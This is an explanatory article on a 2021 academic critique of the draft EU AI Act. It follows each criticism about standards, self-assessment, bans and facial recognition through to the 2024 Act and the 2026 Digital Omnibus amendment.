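# Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's critique of the draft EU AI Act, and what became of it

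## The 2021 proposal and the article that criticised it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a text (the 2021 draft) on 21 April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, negotiated changes and adopted the law in 2024 (the 2024 Act). They amended it in 2026.

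Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, gave an early, detailed and largely critical reading of the 2021 draft. Much of their criticism stems from the Commission's decision to regulate software that ranks job applicants or helps the police identify suspects with the kind of law the EU uses to keep dangerous toys and lifts off the market.

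### How the EU regulates a toy

Lawyers call the model the New Legislative Framework. It dates from 1985, when it was called the New Approach, and covers products including toys, lifts, medical devices and protective equipment.

The law on toys gives the firm only broad requirements, such as that the toy must be safe for the children who use it. The detail comes from a harmonised standard, a technical document that a private European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Trampolines have their own standard (EN 71-14), as do chemistry sets (EN 71-4). The firm may ignore the standard and work out for itself what the law requires. If it follows the standard, it gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities must assume the trampoline meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

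Before the trampoline goes on sale, someone has to check it against those requirements, a step called the conformity assessment. For many products the manufacturer does this alone. For others, an independent organisation known as a notified body has to approve the result. Notified bodies are typically private certification firms, and the manufacturer chooses which one to use. The Dutch Liftinstituut, for example, certifies lifts. The rationale is that the manufacturer should do the checking because it knows the design and production process better than any official could.

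The manufacturer then puts the letters CE on the trampoline, which allows it to move freely through the EU. Manufacturers therefore need to meet only one set of requirements and complete one assessment for the whole market. Public authorities get involved mostly after the product is on the market. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which can demand information, impose penalties and take products off the market. These controls developed over the two decades before 2021 and were modelled on the monitoring of medicines for side effects.

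Medicines go through a stricter procedure, in which a public authority, such as the European Medicines Agency, assesses the product and decides whether to allow it onto the market. Under the New Legislative Framework, no public authority has to assess a trampoline before it goes on sale.

### From toys to AI

The European Parliament's official summary of the proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), gives the proposal's purpose as a uniform legal framework for developing, marketing and using AI in conformity with EU values. The Commission wanted to remove barriers to trade and protect fundamental rights, and it based nearly all of the draft on the EU's power to make rules for the internal market. It took the draft's regulatory mechanisms from product law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that much of the wording comes from a 2008 Decision that serves as a template for EU laws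 on the marketing of products.

The Commission graded its rules by risk, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius sort them into four levels. The draft banned practices at the top level, those with an unacceptable risk, either outright or with exceptions. These were certain kinds of manipulation, "social scoring" by public authorities, and live biometric identification by the police in public places.

High-risk systems come next, and most of the draft concerned them. An AI system could fall into this class because it was, or was a safety component of, a product already under EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device. Or it could be a standalone system for use in one of eight areas:

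- biometric identification and categorisation
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democracy

The Commission could later add new uses within these areas, unless Parliament or the Council objected, but it could not add a ninth area.

The draft required only disclosure for limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and tools for making deepfakes. It classed everything else as minimal risk, for which the Commission and the member states would merely encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

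Only the high-risk rules really follow the same procedure as the rules for the trampoline. A firm that sold software for ranking job applicants would have to have quality and risk management systems, use relevant and representative training data, write technical documentation, build in logging, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. These requirements correspond to the broad safety requirements for toys, and standards would again supply the detail. In most cases the firm would assess its own system, apply the CE mark, enter the system in a public database and sell it across the EU. Market surveillance authorities would monitor it once it was on sale.

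The draft divided duties between providers and users, with nearly all of them falling on providers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A user, which the 2024 Act renamed a "deployer", is whoever uses the system in a professional capacity. Users of high-risk systems had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report new risks to the provider. In the hiring example, the employer is the user. The applicant whom the software ranks is neither provider nor user, so the draft gave them no role.

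One company can be both provider and user, for instance when it builds a hiring tool for its own HR department. A user can also become a provider by substantially modifying a system or using it for a purpose the original provider did not intend.

The draft borrowed its model from the New Legislative Framework, but according to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, no earlier law under that framework had placed obligations on users after a product's installation or first use. Their best example of how hard it is to separate providers from users is GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI offered in 2021 through a programming interface. The draft obliged the provider of a "bot" to design it so that people would know they were dealing with a machine. If someone used GPT-3 to write posts for an automated Twitter account, it was unclear whether the provider would be OpenAI or the customer. If it were OpenAI,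 the model might have to label every string of text it returned, whatever the customer wanted the text for. If it were the customer, a person who had only typed in some settings would take on a manufacturer's duties. They suggest that the law could drop the distinction and allow for hybrids of the two roles. Tighter wording would not have removed the difficulty, because a trampoline is more or less finished when it leaves the factory and a general-purpose model is not finished when it is released.

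### What the article argued

Michael Veale was a lecturer in digital rights and regulation at University College London, and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius was a professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen, when they wrote the article. Veale works on data protection and machine learning, and Zuiderveen Borgesius works on privacy and discrimination. A preprint went online in July 2021, and the final version appeared later that year in *Computer Law Review International* 22(4), pages 97–112.

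Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called the proposal the first attempt anywhere to regulate AI across all sectors. They found it sensible to grade the rules by risk, prohibit some practices and open a database of systems to public scrutiny, but argued that the parts did not form a coherent whole. The Commission had combined product safety law of the 1980s, fundamental rights, surveillance law and consumer protection in a draft that looked more complete than it was. The bans were so narrow that they might catch very little. Private standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would write the real rules, and providers would assess their own compliance. The disclosure duties added little to existing law, and people harmed by an AI system had no way to complain. Because the draft covered all AI systems but regulated only a few, it might also stop member states from making their own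 rules for the rest. Overall, they warned, the law "may contribute to deregulation more than it raises the regulatory bar".

Some of these claims concern what the draft contained, such as whether it gave affected people a right to complain, and anyone could check them in 2021. Others are forecasts of how standards bodies, companies and courts would behave once the law applied. The claim that standards would be the place "where the real rule-making" occurs is a forecast, though decades of experience in other product sectors support it. The forecasts deserve more caution, since practice under the Act may yet confirm or refute them.

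### Reception, and the question of influence

The article attracted readers quickly and continued to attract them. By mid-2026, its page on SSRN, an online repository of scholarly papers, showed 7,331 downloads and 20,388 abstract views, though these figures don't show whether readers agreed with it.

The law scholar Margot Kaminski reviewed the article in Jotwell in October 2021. She called it "helpful and evenhanded" and thought information lawyers badly needed such a guide, since the law of toys and lifts was entirely foreign to most of them. She also drew the broader lesson that the choice of a legal regime shapes how a technology is understood in law from then on. Her one regret was that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had not said more about people on the receiving end of AI. They treated the missing right to complain mainly as poor regulatory design, because it left nobody to press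 a passive regulator into action. Kaminski thought the omission "more shocking" to readers used to the EU's data protection law, which emphasises individual rights, and she wondered whether other EU laws might fill the gap. Her praise carries slightly less weight because Jotwell's full name is *The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*, and because Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thank the participants of a workshop she had convened.

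People who were trying to change the draft also cited the article. In *Commentary to the Commission's proposal for the "AI Act"*, a response from the University of Aberdeen's Centre for Commercial Law, Cserne, Ducato and Živković quote it on the uneasy mixture of trade and fundamental rights. They also cite it on the danger that European firms would sell systems abroad that they could not lawfully sell at home, and on how harm from manipulation can build up gradually. They make some of the article's other points in their own words, including the worry about national rules for systems outside the high-risk class.

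Later amendments that match the article's criticisms don't show that it changed the law, because others had made several of the same criticisms before the preprint appeared. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published their Joint Opinion 5/2021 on 18 June 2021. They called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in public spaces and described the absence of affected individuals from the text as a "blind spot". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote both points and credit the two bodies. They also mention a campaign against biometric surveillance by more than 60 non-governmental organisations. Scholars had been criticising private standards since at least 1990.

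More critics followed, and some of them were in touch with one another. In *Expert opinion*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Edwards (2022) set out four problems with the draft and four solutions. A separate briefing for EU policymakers recommended specific changes. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thank Lilian Edwards, among others, for comments or discussion. An official who took up an idea from this circle might have got it from any of several people.

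The 2024 Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the 2021 draft lacked and which Parliament and the Council added during the negotiations. The chapter resolves, at least in part, the puzzle about GPT-3. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the negotiations were under way, and that is a far more obvious reason for lawmakers to have turned to such models than a passage in a law journal.

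Proof of direct influence would have to come from inside the legislature, such as a written justification for an amendment or a Council working paper that cites the article for the change it proposes. The Aberdeen response is a different, weaker kind of evidence, because its authors were addressing the lawmakers and had no vote themselves. Where the final law matches the article, it is fair to conclude that lawmakers adopted a position that the article, among others, had suggested.

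### From draft to law

The 2024 Act was signed on 13 June 2024 and published on 12 July 2024, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law. It took effect in stages, starting with the bans in February 2025. The high-risk rules were to follow from August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

It did so through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Sources give different dates for the adoption of this amendment. The European Parliament's research page *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The dates to follow are those in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws: Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act*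 (2026) confirms the June vote, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining.

As of December 2026, the bans have applied for almost two years, but the high-risk rules, the main target of the article's criticism, do not yet apply.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| July 2021 | The preprint of the article appears |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and the Council sign the AI Act, which enters into force on 1 August |
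| 2 February 2025 | The first bans begin to apply |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign the Digital Omnibus on AI, which enters into force on 27 July |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules begin to apply, without those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules are due to apply to systems in the listed areas of use |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules are due to apply to AI in regulated products |

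## High-risk systems: private standards and self-assessment

The 2021 draft would have required a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants to train it on data that is relevant, representative, complete and free of errors. Few real datasets are free of errors, and a recital (one of the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law) softened the duty, so that the data had to meet the criteria only "sufficiently" and in view of the system's purpose. The firm would still have had to decide how far the people in the training data may differ from actual applicants, and how many wrong labels are too many. The 2024 Act moved the softer wording into the article itself, but left both questions open.

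Because of this vagueness, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected providers to follow harmonised standards in practice. A firm could interpret the requirements itself, but following a standard would be cheaper, because someone else had already interpreted them, and safer, because the firm's system would be presumed to conform. Under the draft, even a firm that didn't follow the relevant standards had to take them into account when managing risks. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore called CEN and CENELEC, the two private organisations that would write the standards, "arguably the most important actors" in the draft, although it named neither.

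The law scholar Harm Schepel had already called the voluntary nature of harmonised standards "pure fiction". A small start-up will almost certainly follow the standards, though a very large AI company with its own lawyers might still prefer its own interpretation of the Act's requirements.

### One firm's conformity assessment

Suppose the firm has finished its CV-screening software and wants to sell it to employers. The 2021 draft listed recruitment as a high-risk use, so the firm would have to carry out a conformity assessment. For this kind of system, that meant "internal control", which the firm would carry out itself, with no outside review required before the first sale. It would check that its quality management system met the legal requirements, then examine its technical documentation to check that the software did too. It would also confirm that its development process and its plan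 for monitoring the software after sale matched that documentation. If satisfied, it would sign a declaration, apply the CE mark and register the system.

The 2024 Act adds a first step, in which a provider in a listed area may argue that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This firm can't make that argument, because such a system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, and scoring applicants on their CVs is profiling. Article 43 requires the firm to use internal control, without a notified body, and Annex VI sets out the same three checks as before. Article 40 keeps the presumption of conformity for firms that follow harmonised standards.

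The recitals of the 2024 Act give a practical reason for this choice: certifiers' experience is in product safety and the risks of AI are different, so outside assessment should stay limited "at least in an initial phase". The Commission may later require notified bodies for hiring software and the other listed uses, as it could have under the draft. But certifiers will gain little experience of hiring software if firms don't have to use them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also point out that notified bodies explain rules to firms and tell regulators how the rules work in practice, so regulators lose a source of information without them. The Act does not address the criticism of self-assessment in the case of the CV-screening firm.

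### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission published its proposal. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that the people most affected by AI would have much influence there. Consumer organisations already struggled to follow standards work for lack of money. Most groups representing people at risk from hiring or policing software had never taken part in it, and some had no organisation at EU level. Industry lobbying is common in standards bodies, so a finished standard may be quite different from the legal requirement it is meant to implement. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) likewise found that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

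Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted the committee's members for a January 2025 report. According to Euronews (2025), it found that 78 of the 143 members, or 55%, represented companies (54) or consultancies (24). Almost a quarter of that group came from US companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society representatives made up 9% of the committee.

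The European Commission gives a different account in its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. It cites a March 2025 questionnaire, run by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be right, because the questionnaire result combines four categories. Civil society's share could still be small, and a consultant might well describe himself as independent. Outsiders can't easily check the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

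A headcount also leaves out who does the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU funds this participation, with average annual grants of about €1.37 million to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions, but the money has to cover standards in all sectors. The Commission concedes that the long process, its cost and a shortage of skills still hold such organisations back.

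The general case for standards is still good. It takes engineers to turn "accuracy" into a test that gives the same result in two laboratories, and many of the engineers who know how work in industry. A committee can also revise a test method more easily than a parliament can amend a law. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) says harmonised standards should remain the main way of showing compliance, with common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself, kept for well-defined exceptional cases.

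This case is convincing for logging formats and test methods, but much less so when the committee has to decide how large a gap a hiring tool may produce between men's and women's scores, which is a question about equality. At a March 2026 hearing held by the EESC, an EU advisory body, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum argued that the EU should stop outsourcing harmonised standards altogether (EESC, 2026). He wanted an accountable body with balanced representation to develop them, and named the US Access Board, which sets accessibility standards, as a model.

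As a fallback, Article 41 of the 2024 Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications on several grounds, including that the standards do too little to protect fundamental rights. In its February reply, the Commission said it had no plans to use this power but would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be deficient. Parliament can object to a standard that the Commission has already cited in the Official Journal, but the Commission decides whether to keep the citation. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised Parliament's lack of a binding veto, and the 2024 Act did not introduce one.

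### Meroni, Fra.bo and a chemistry set

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also raised a legal objection that reaches well beyond AI, warning that the draft might "plant a constitutional bomb" under the whole New Legislative Framework.

The objection rests on the Meroni doctrine, which comes from a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had left private bodies to run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel firm, contested what it had to pay. The Court held that a European authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can supervise their use, but may not delegate wide discretion to make policy.

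Harmonised standards escape the doctrine only if they are voluntary documents written by private bodies, because then the Commission has delegated no public power. The Court has made this harder to argue. In *Fra.bo* (2012), a private German association had withdrawn its certificate from an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings. German law presumed that products certified by the association were compliant, and fittings were very difficult to sell without the certificate. The Court applied the EU's rules on the free movement of goods to the association because it controlled access to the market in practice.

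If courts can review private standards bodies in this way because those bodies make public rules, it looks very much as though the Commission has delegated rule-making to them. Defenders of the system can reply that the legislature has set the essential requirements and that CEN and CENELEC only fill in technical detail under supervision. That reply works less well for AI than it does for trampolines, where it works fairly well, because the "detail" for AI includes decisions about discrimination and human oversight.

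The Court had gone further before the article appeared. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over defective stone used in a building, it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The Court built on that ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* on 5 March 2024. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, including EN 71-4 on chemistry sets. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled against it, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards have legal effects and people must be able to consult the law.

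This does much to answer Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's complaint in 2021 that a standard usually cost a few hundred euros to buy. The Commission now accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. In its view, however, a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal has cited it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. That is a fair reading, since the judgment was based on the standards' legal effects. But it means that people gain the right to read a standard only after most of the opportunity to influence it has passed. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, but a copy can be expensive. DIN (2026), the German standards body, offered the draft of the first AI Act standard from €149.80.

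*Public.Resource.Org* made it harder to argue that harmonised standards are merely private texts. But the case concerned access to documents and did not settle whether the system breaches the Meroni doctrine.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory relied on the last two judgments in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions. It had first asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and the minutes of one working group, but the Commission said it had no such documents. The complaint of 16 July 2025 became case 1974/2025/MIK. The organisation wanted the affiliations and minutes to be published, consultants to name their clients, and the committee to have a better balance of interests.

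The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produce them. One of Anjinho's questions was how that statement was compatible with *James Elliott*, in which the Court had required the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

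The Commission's reply of 12 February 2026 was more careful. The Commission still regarded the technical content as a matter for CEN and CENELEC, but accepted responsibility for monitoring their work and checking the result. It issues the request for the standards and receives a progress report every six months. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee, where they may advise but not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with, among other things, the level of detail and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also rejected the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for quality management under the Act, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense. These signs of real supervision count against the idea that the Commission simply accepts whatever the committee produces.

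The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She was satisfied that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She still suggested ways for the Commission to push the standards bodies towards more transparency. Her announcement two days later was titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

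An Ombudsman can judge how the Commission behaves within the system, but her suggestions aren't binding and she can't decide whether the system is lawful. Changing it is up to Parliament and the Council, which have yet to adopt the Commission's proposal to replace the general EU law on standards. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal that October in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. Adach lists new requirements on transparency and inclusivity, easier access to standards, and changes to common specifications. As of December 2026, the criticism of private rule-making has been partly addressed. People can obtain the cited standards and the Commission examines them closely, but private committees still write them, largely out of public view.

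### The standards arrive late

In 2021 the Commission expected the first AI Act standards to appear in the Official Journal in 2024 or 2025, about when the law would begin to apply. In May 2023, before the Act was final, it asked CEN and CENELEC to draft the standards, and it revised the request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

The first standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026, more than nine months after the end of the Commission's forecast period. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it part of a broader suite of standards and says it applies to all sectors. The CV-screening firm can use it for the first of its three checks, but it gives the firm no presumption of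 conformity for its training data, so the questions about representativeness and wrong labels are still open.

By November 2025 the delay had begun to affect the law's timetable. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which became the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have started the high-risk rules only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, with fixed dates as a backstop. The start date would therefore have depended partly on how quickly a private committee worked. Parliament and the Council dropped the requirement for confirmation and kept the fixed dates.

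The postponement is some of the best evidence for the article's premise that firms can't realistically apply the legal requirements without standards. It isn't conclusive, because national authorities were also late. But if the requirements had been clear enough to follow directly, missing standards would have been a much weaker reason to postpone them.

### Would anyone need a notified body?

In the 2021 draft, biometrics was the only listed area where the Act itself provided for notified bodies. A provider of remote identification software, such as facial recognition for camera networks, needed one only until harmonised standards or common specifications existed, after which it could assess itself. Because the Commission hoped to have standards before the rules applied, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that these notified bodies might never be required. Products containing AI, such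 as medical devices, would still need a notified body if the laws covering those products already required one.

Article 43 of the 2024 Act keeps the arrangement and extends it to emotion recognition and biometric categorisation by sensitive traits. A provider that applies harmonised standards may choose between internal control and the procedure in Annex VII, in which a notified body examines its quality management system and technical documentation. The provider must use Annex VII if the standards don't exist or if it follows them only in part. For systems meant for the police or immigration authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body.

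If the high-risk rules had started in August 2026 as planned, the prediction would have failed at once, because there were no harmonised standards to apply and every new biometric system in this class would have needed an outside assessment. EN 18286 doesn't change that. It covers the provider's organisation, while the choice in Article 43 depends on standards for the system itself, on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The postponement gave CEN and CENELEC until 2 December 2027 to deliver those standards. If they do, biometric providers that follow the standards in full can avoid notified bodies from the first day, much as predicted. If they are late again, providers will need notified bodies until the standards are ready. Neither outcome addresses the underlying criticism, because outside scrutiny of facial recognition would still depend on whether the standards were finished.

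### Sensitive data for detecting bias

The CV-screening firm needs to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority to check whether its software disadvantages them. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, restricts the use of such data and had no specific exception for detecting bias. The 2021 draft created one, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the exception excluded all other providers and did not allow data brokers to collect the data on a provider's behalf.

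The 2024 Act kept the exception just as narrow and added safeguards. A provider must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice, must not pass the sensitive data on, and must delete it after correcting the bias. The Commission's November 2025 proposal extended the permission to deployers and to providers of AI systems outside the high-risk class, subject to safeguards, though Parliament and the Council negotiated over the wording before adopting the amendment. The Commission's version partly addresses the criticism. A firm whose software falls outside the high-risk class could use sensitive data to test it for bias, but would still have to obtain that data without a broker.

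## Banned practices and disclosure duties

Most of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025. There was disagreement from the start about whether the law should ban anything. The Commission set up an expert group on AI in 2018, and members soon reported that industry pressure had led the group to drop the term "red lines" from its recommendations. A leaked version of a later Commission White Paper included a moratorium on facial recognition, but the Commission removed it before publication.

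The 2021 draft contained four bans, and the European Commission now counts nine. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suspected that the Commission cared more about the rhetorical value of the original four than about their practical effect.

| Practice | 2021 draft | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ban on subliminal techniques meant to distort behaviour, if physical or psychological harm is likely | Ban also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques and unintended effects, but only if significant harm is likely |
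| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Ban limited to age and disability | Ban also covers a person's social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | High-risk | Ban if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases | No specific rule | Ban |
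| Emotion recognition | Duty to notify people | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Duty to notify people | Ban on inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Ban with exceptions | Ban with narrower exceptions |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Duty to label deepfakes | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

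A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The draft had set the limits at €30 million and 6%. Fines under Article 5, which contains the bans, have been possible only since August 2025. As of December 2026, no fine or court ruling under that article is publicly known.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, are the best evidence of how authorities will interpret the bans. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* makes clear, and the Court of Justice has final authority over how the bans are interpreted.

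### An inaudible sound in a truck

The first ban in the 2021 draft covered AI systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort someone's behaviour, in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The second applied the same tests to systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the draft's ban was narrower than the usual meaning of manipulation. A manipulator covertly exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making for his own ends, whether or not harm follows. The draft allowed manipulation that was unlikely to harm an individual. It also made slow harm hard to prove, because damage can build up over months without any single serious event. Few vendors would also admit intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

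In a briefing, a Commission official illustrated the first ban with an inaudible sound that pushes truck drivers to drive longer than is healthy and safe. AI would find the most effective frequency. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the example was almost fantastical, but it is a useful test of both texts.

Suppose a haulage firm buys such a system. The technique is subliminal, the firm uses it to keep drivers at the wheel, and exhausted drivers are likely to crash, so the 2021 draft's ban applies to the firm if an authority can prove its purpose. The vendor can avoid the ban by arguing that it sold a general tool for tuning cabin sound and that the customer chose the settings. If each driver only loses a little sleep every night for years because of the sound, the authority will also struggle to show the harm.

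The 2024 Act covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so the authority doesn't have to prove what the firm or the vendor intended. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists sounds too quiet for people to hear among its examples of subliminal techniques. It also expects providers to keep a system off the market if people are reasonably likely to use it in a banned way, even if the system is general-purpose. That weakens the vendor's excuse, although a court might not agree with the guidelines.

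In other respects the authority must prove more than it would have under the draft. It must show that the sound appreciably impaired the drivers' ability to make an informed decision, that they drove on when they would otherwise have stopped, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely, where the draft required only "harm". A crash would qualify, but a headache at the end of each shift might not, since the Commission puts bruises and temporary discomfort below the threshold. The years of lost sleep might qualify, because the Commission counts cumulative effects and accepts that short-lived effects may become significant if they occur often.

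The 2024 Act widened the ban in several smaller ways. It covers harm to groups as well as individuals, and the Commission counts financial harm. It still excludes distortion caused by outside factors that the provider or deployer could not reasonably foresee or control. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had criticised a similar exclusion because it left out harm from how users treat each other, such as discriminatory ratings on a dating app.

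They also argued that the bans added little to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. The truck drivers are a good counterexample, since they are employees and the directive protects consumers. But the objection is still largely right for consumers. The European Commission acknowledges that consumer law, unlike the bans, has no threshold of significant harm, so it will usually be easier to use against a manipulative shopping app.

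Chatbots have made the manipulation bans look less far-fetched than they did in 2021. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages users to exercise without rest or water until one of them has a heart attack. The ban could apply even if the provider wanted only to make people healthier, because the Act drops the 2021 draft's requirement to prove intent. The Act also leaves room for harm that builds up, but it sets a higher threshold for that harm, so it only partly addresses the criticism of the bans.

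### Social scoring outside government

The draft banned public authorities, and anyone acting for them, from using AI to score people's trustworthiness if the score led to treatment that was unjustified or disproportionate, or that harmed people in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw little sense in limiting the draft's ban on social scoring to public authorities. Private companies control services such as transport, deliveries and telecommunications, and being excluded from those can hurt people as much as being excluded from a public service. The 2024 Act removed the limit. It also dropped the undefined word "trustworthiness", and the ban now covers evaluating or classifying people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics.

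The word "context" was also a problem, because a welfare office might argue that credit card records and benefit payments belong to the same context since both involve money. The example the Commission gave in 2021 helps only with the easy case. It described a system for finding children in need of social care, which would be out of context if it relied on trivial matters such as a parent's missed doctor's appointment.

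The 2024 Act kept the word "context" but did not define it. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports another example from the guidelines, in which an insurer engages in unacceptable social scoring by using people's spending and financial information to decide whether they qualify for life insurance. Some ordinary credit scoring is lawful. The insurer example suggests that the Commission would reject the welfare office's argument that two dealings share a context merely because both involve money.

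Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also expected everyone involved to deny responsibility. A vendor would blame the authority that used the score, and the authority would say the score was only one factor in its decision. The ban in the 2024 Act still covers only scores "leading to" bad treatment, and Article 5 does not specify how large a part the score must play. The Act addresses the objection about private companies but only partly addresses the one about vague terms.

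### Facial recognition

The draft's fourth ban covered police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in publicly accessible places. It allowed exceptions for finding victims and missing children, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and tracing suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The 2024 Act raises that threshold to four years and limits the last exception to a list of serious offences. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found several gaps in the ban, which lawmakers handled in very different ways.

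The draft banned only the use of live biometric identification systems, so a European company could still sell them to a repressive government. The French firm Idemia had sold facial recognition to the Shanghai police, and the Dutch firm Noldus had sold software for analysing facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security. The gap remains in the Act, as the European Commission confirms that the ban on live identification, unlike the Act's other original bans, applies only to use.

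A ban on placing the systems on the market might not have stopped the exports either, because the Act defines "placing on the market" as making a system available on the Union market. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), likewise covers providers who place systems on the market "in the Union". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius assumed that the manipulation bans would cover sales to oppressive regimes, which is doubtful for the same reason. Export controls suit the problem better, and the EU's regulation on dual-use goods already covers some of these sales.

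The draft banned only live biometric identification and classed later searches of footage as high-risk, so the police could film a protest and identify the participants the next day. The 2024 Act doesn't ban these later searches outright, but Article 26 forbids untargeted ones with no link to a crime. It also requires the police to get authorisation to search for a particular suspect, except when first identifying a potential suspect. These limits don't apply yet, because the EU postponed Article 26 and other high-risk rules to December 2027.

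The ban on live facial recognition covers only police use, so a stadium operator using it for crowd control fell outside the draft ban and still falls outside the final one. The General Data Protection Regulation narrows this gap. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, it would require valid consent from every person scanned unless a national law allowed the scanning, and such consent is practically impossible to get. The new ban on scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build databases applies to companies as well as the police.

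The draft required a court or independent body to approve each "individual use" but did not explain what that meant. The phrase could have meant one search for one child, or a standing permission to look for everyone on a list of missing children. The draft did not explicitly require anyone to publish how many authorisations were granted.

The 2024 Act is much better here. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual, and the authorising body must check that the use is limited in time, place and people covered. This wording leaves less room for a permission that covers a whole list, although it doesn't expressly exclude one. The police must also report each use to two national authorities, which report annually to the Commission, and the Commission publishes aggregate figures.

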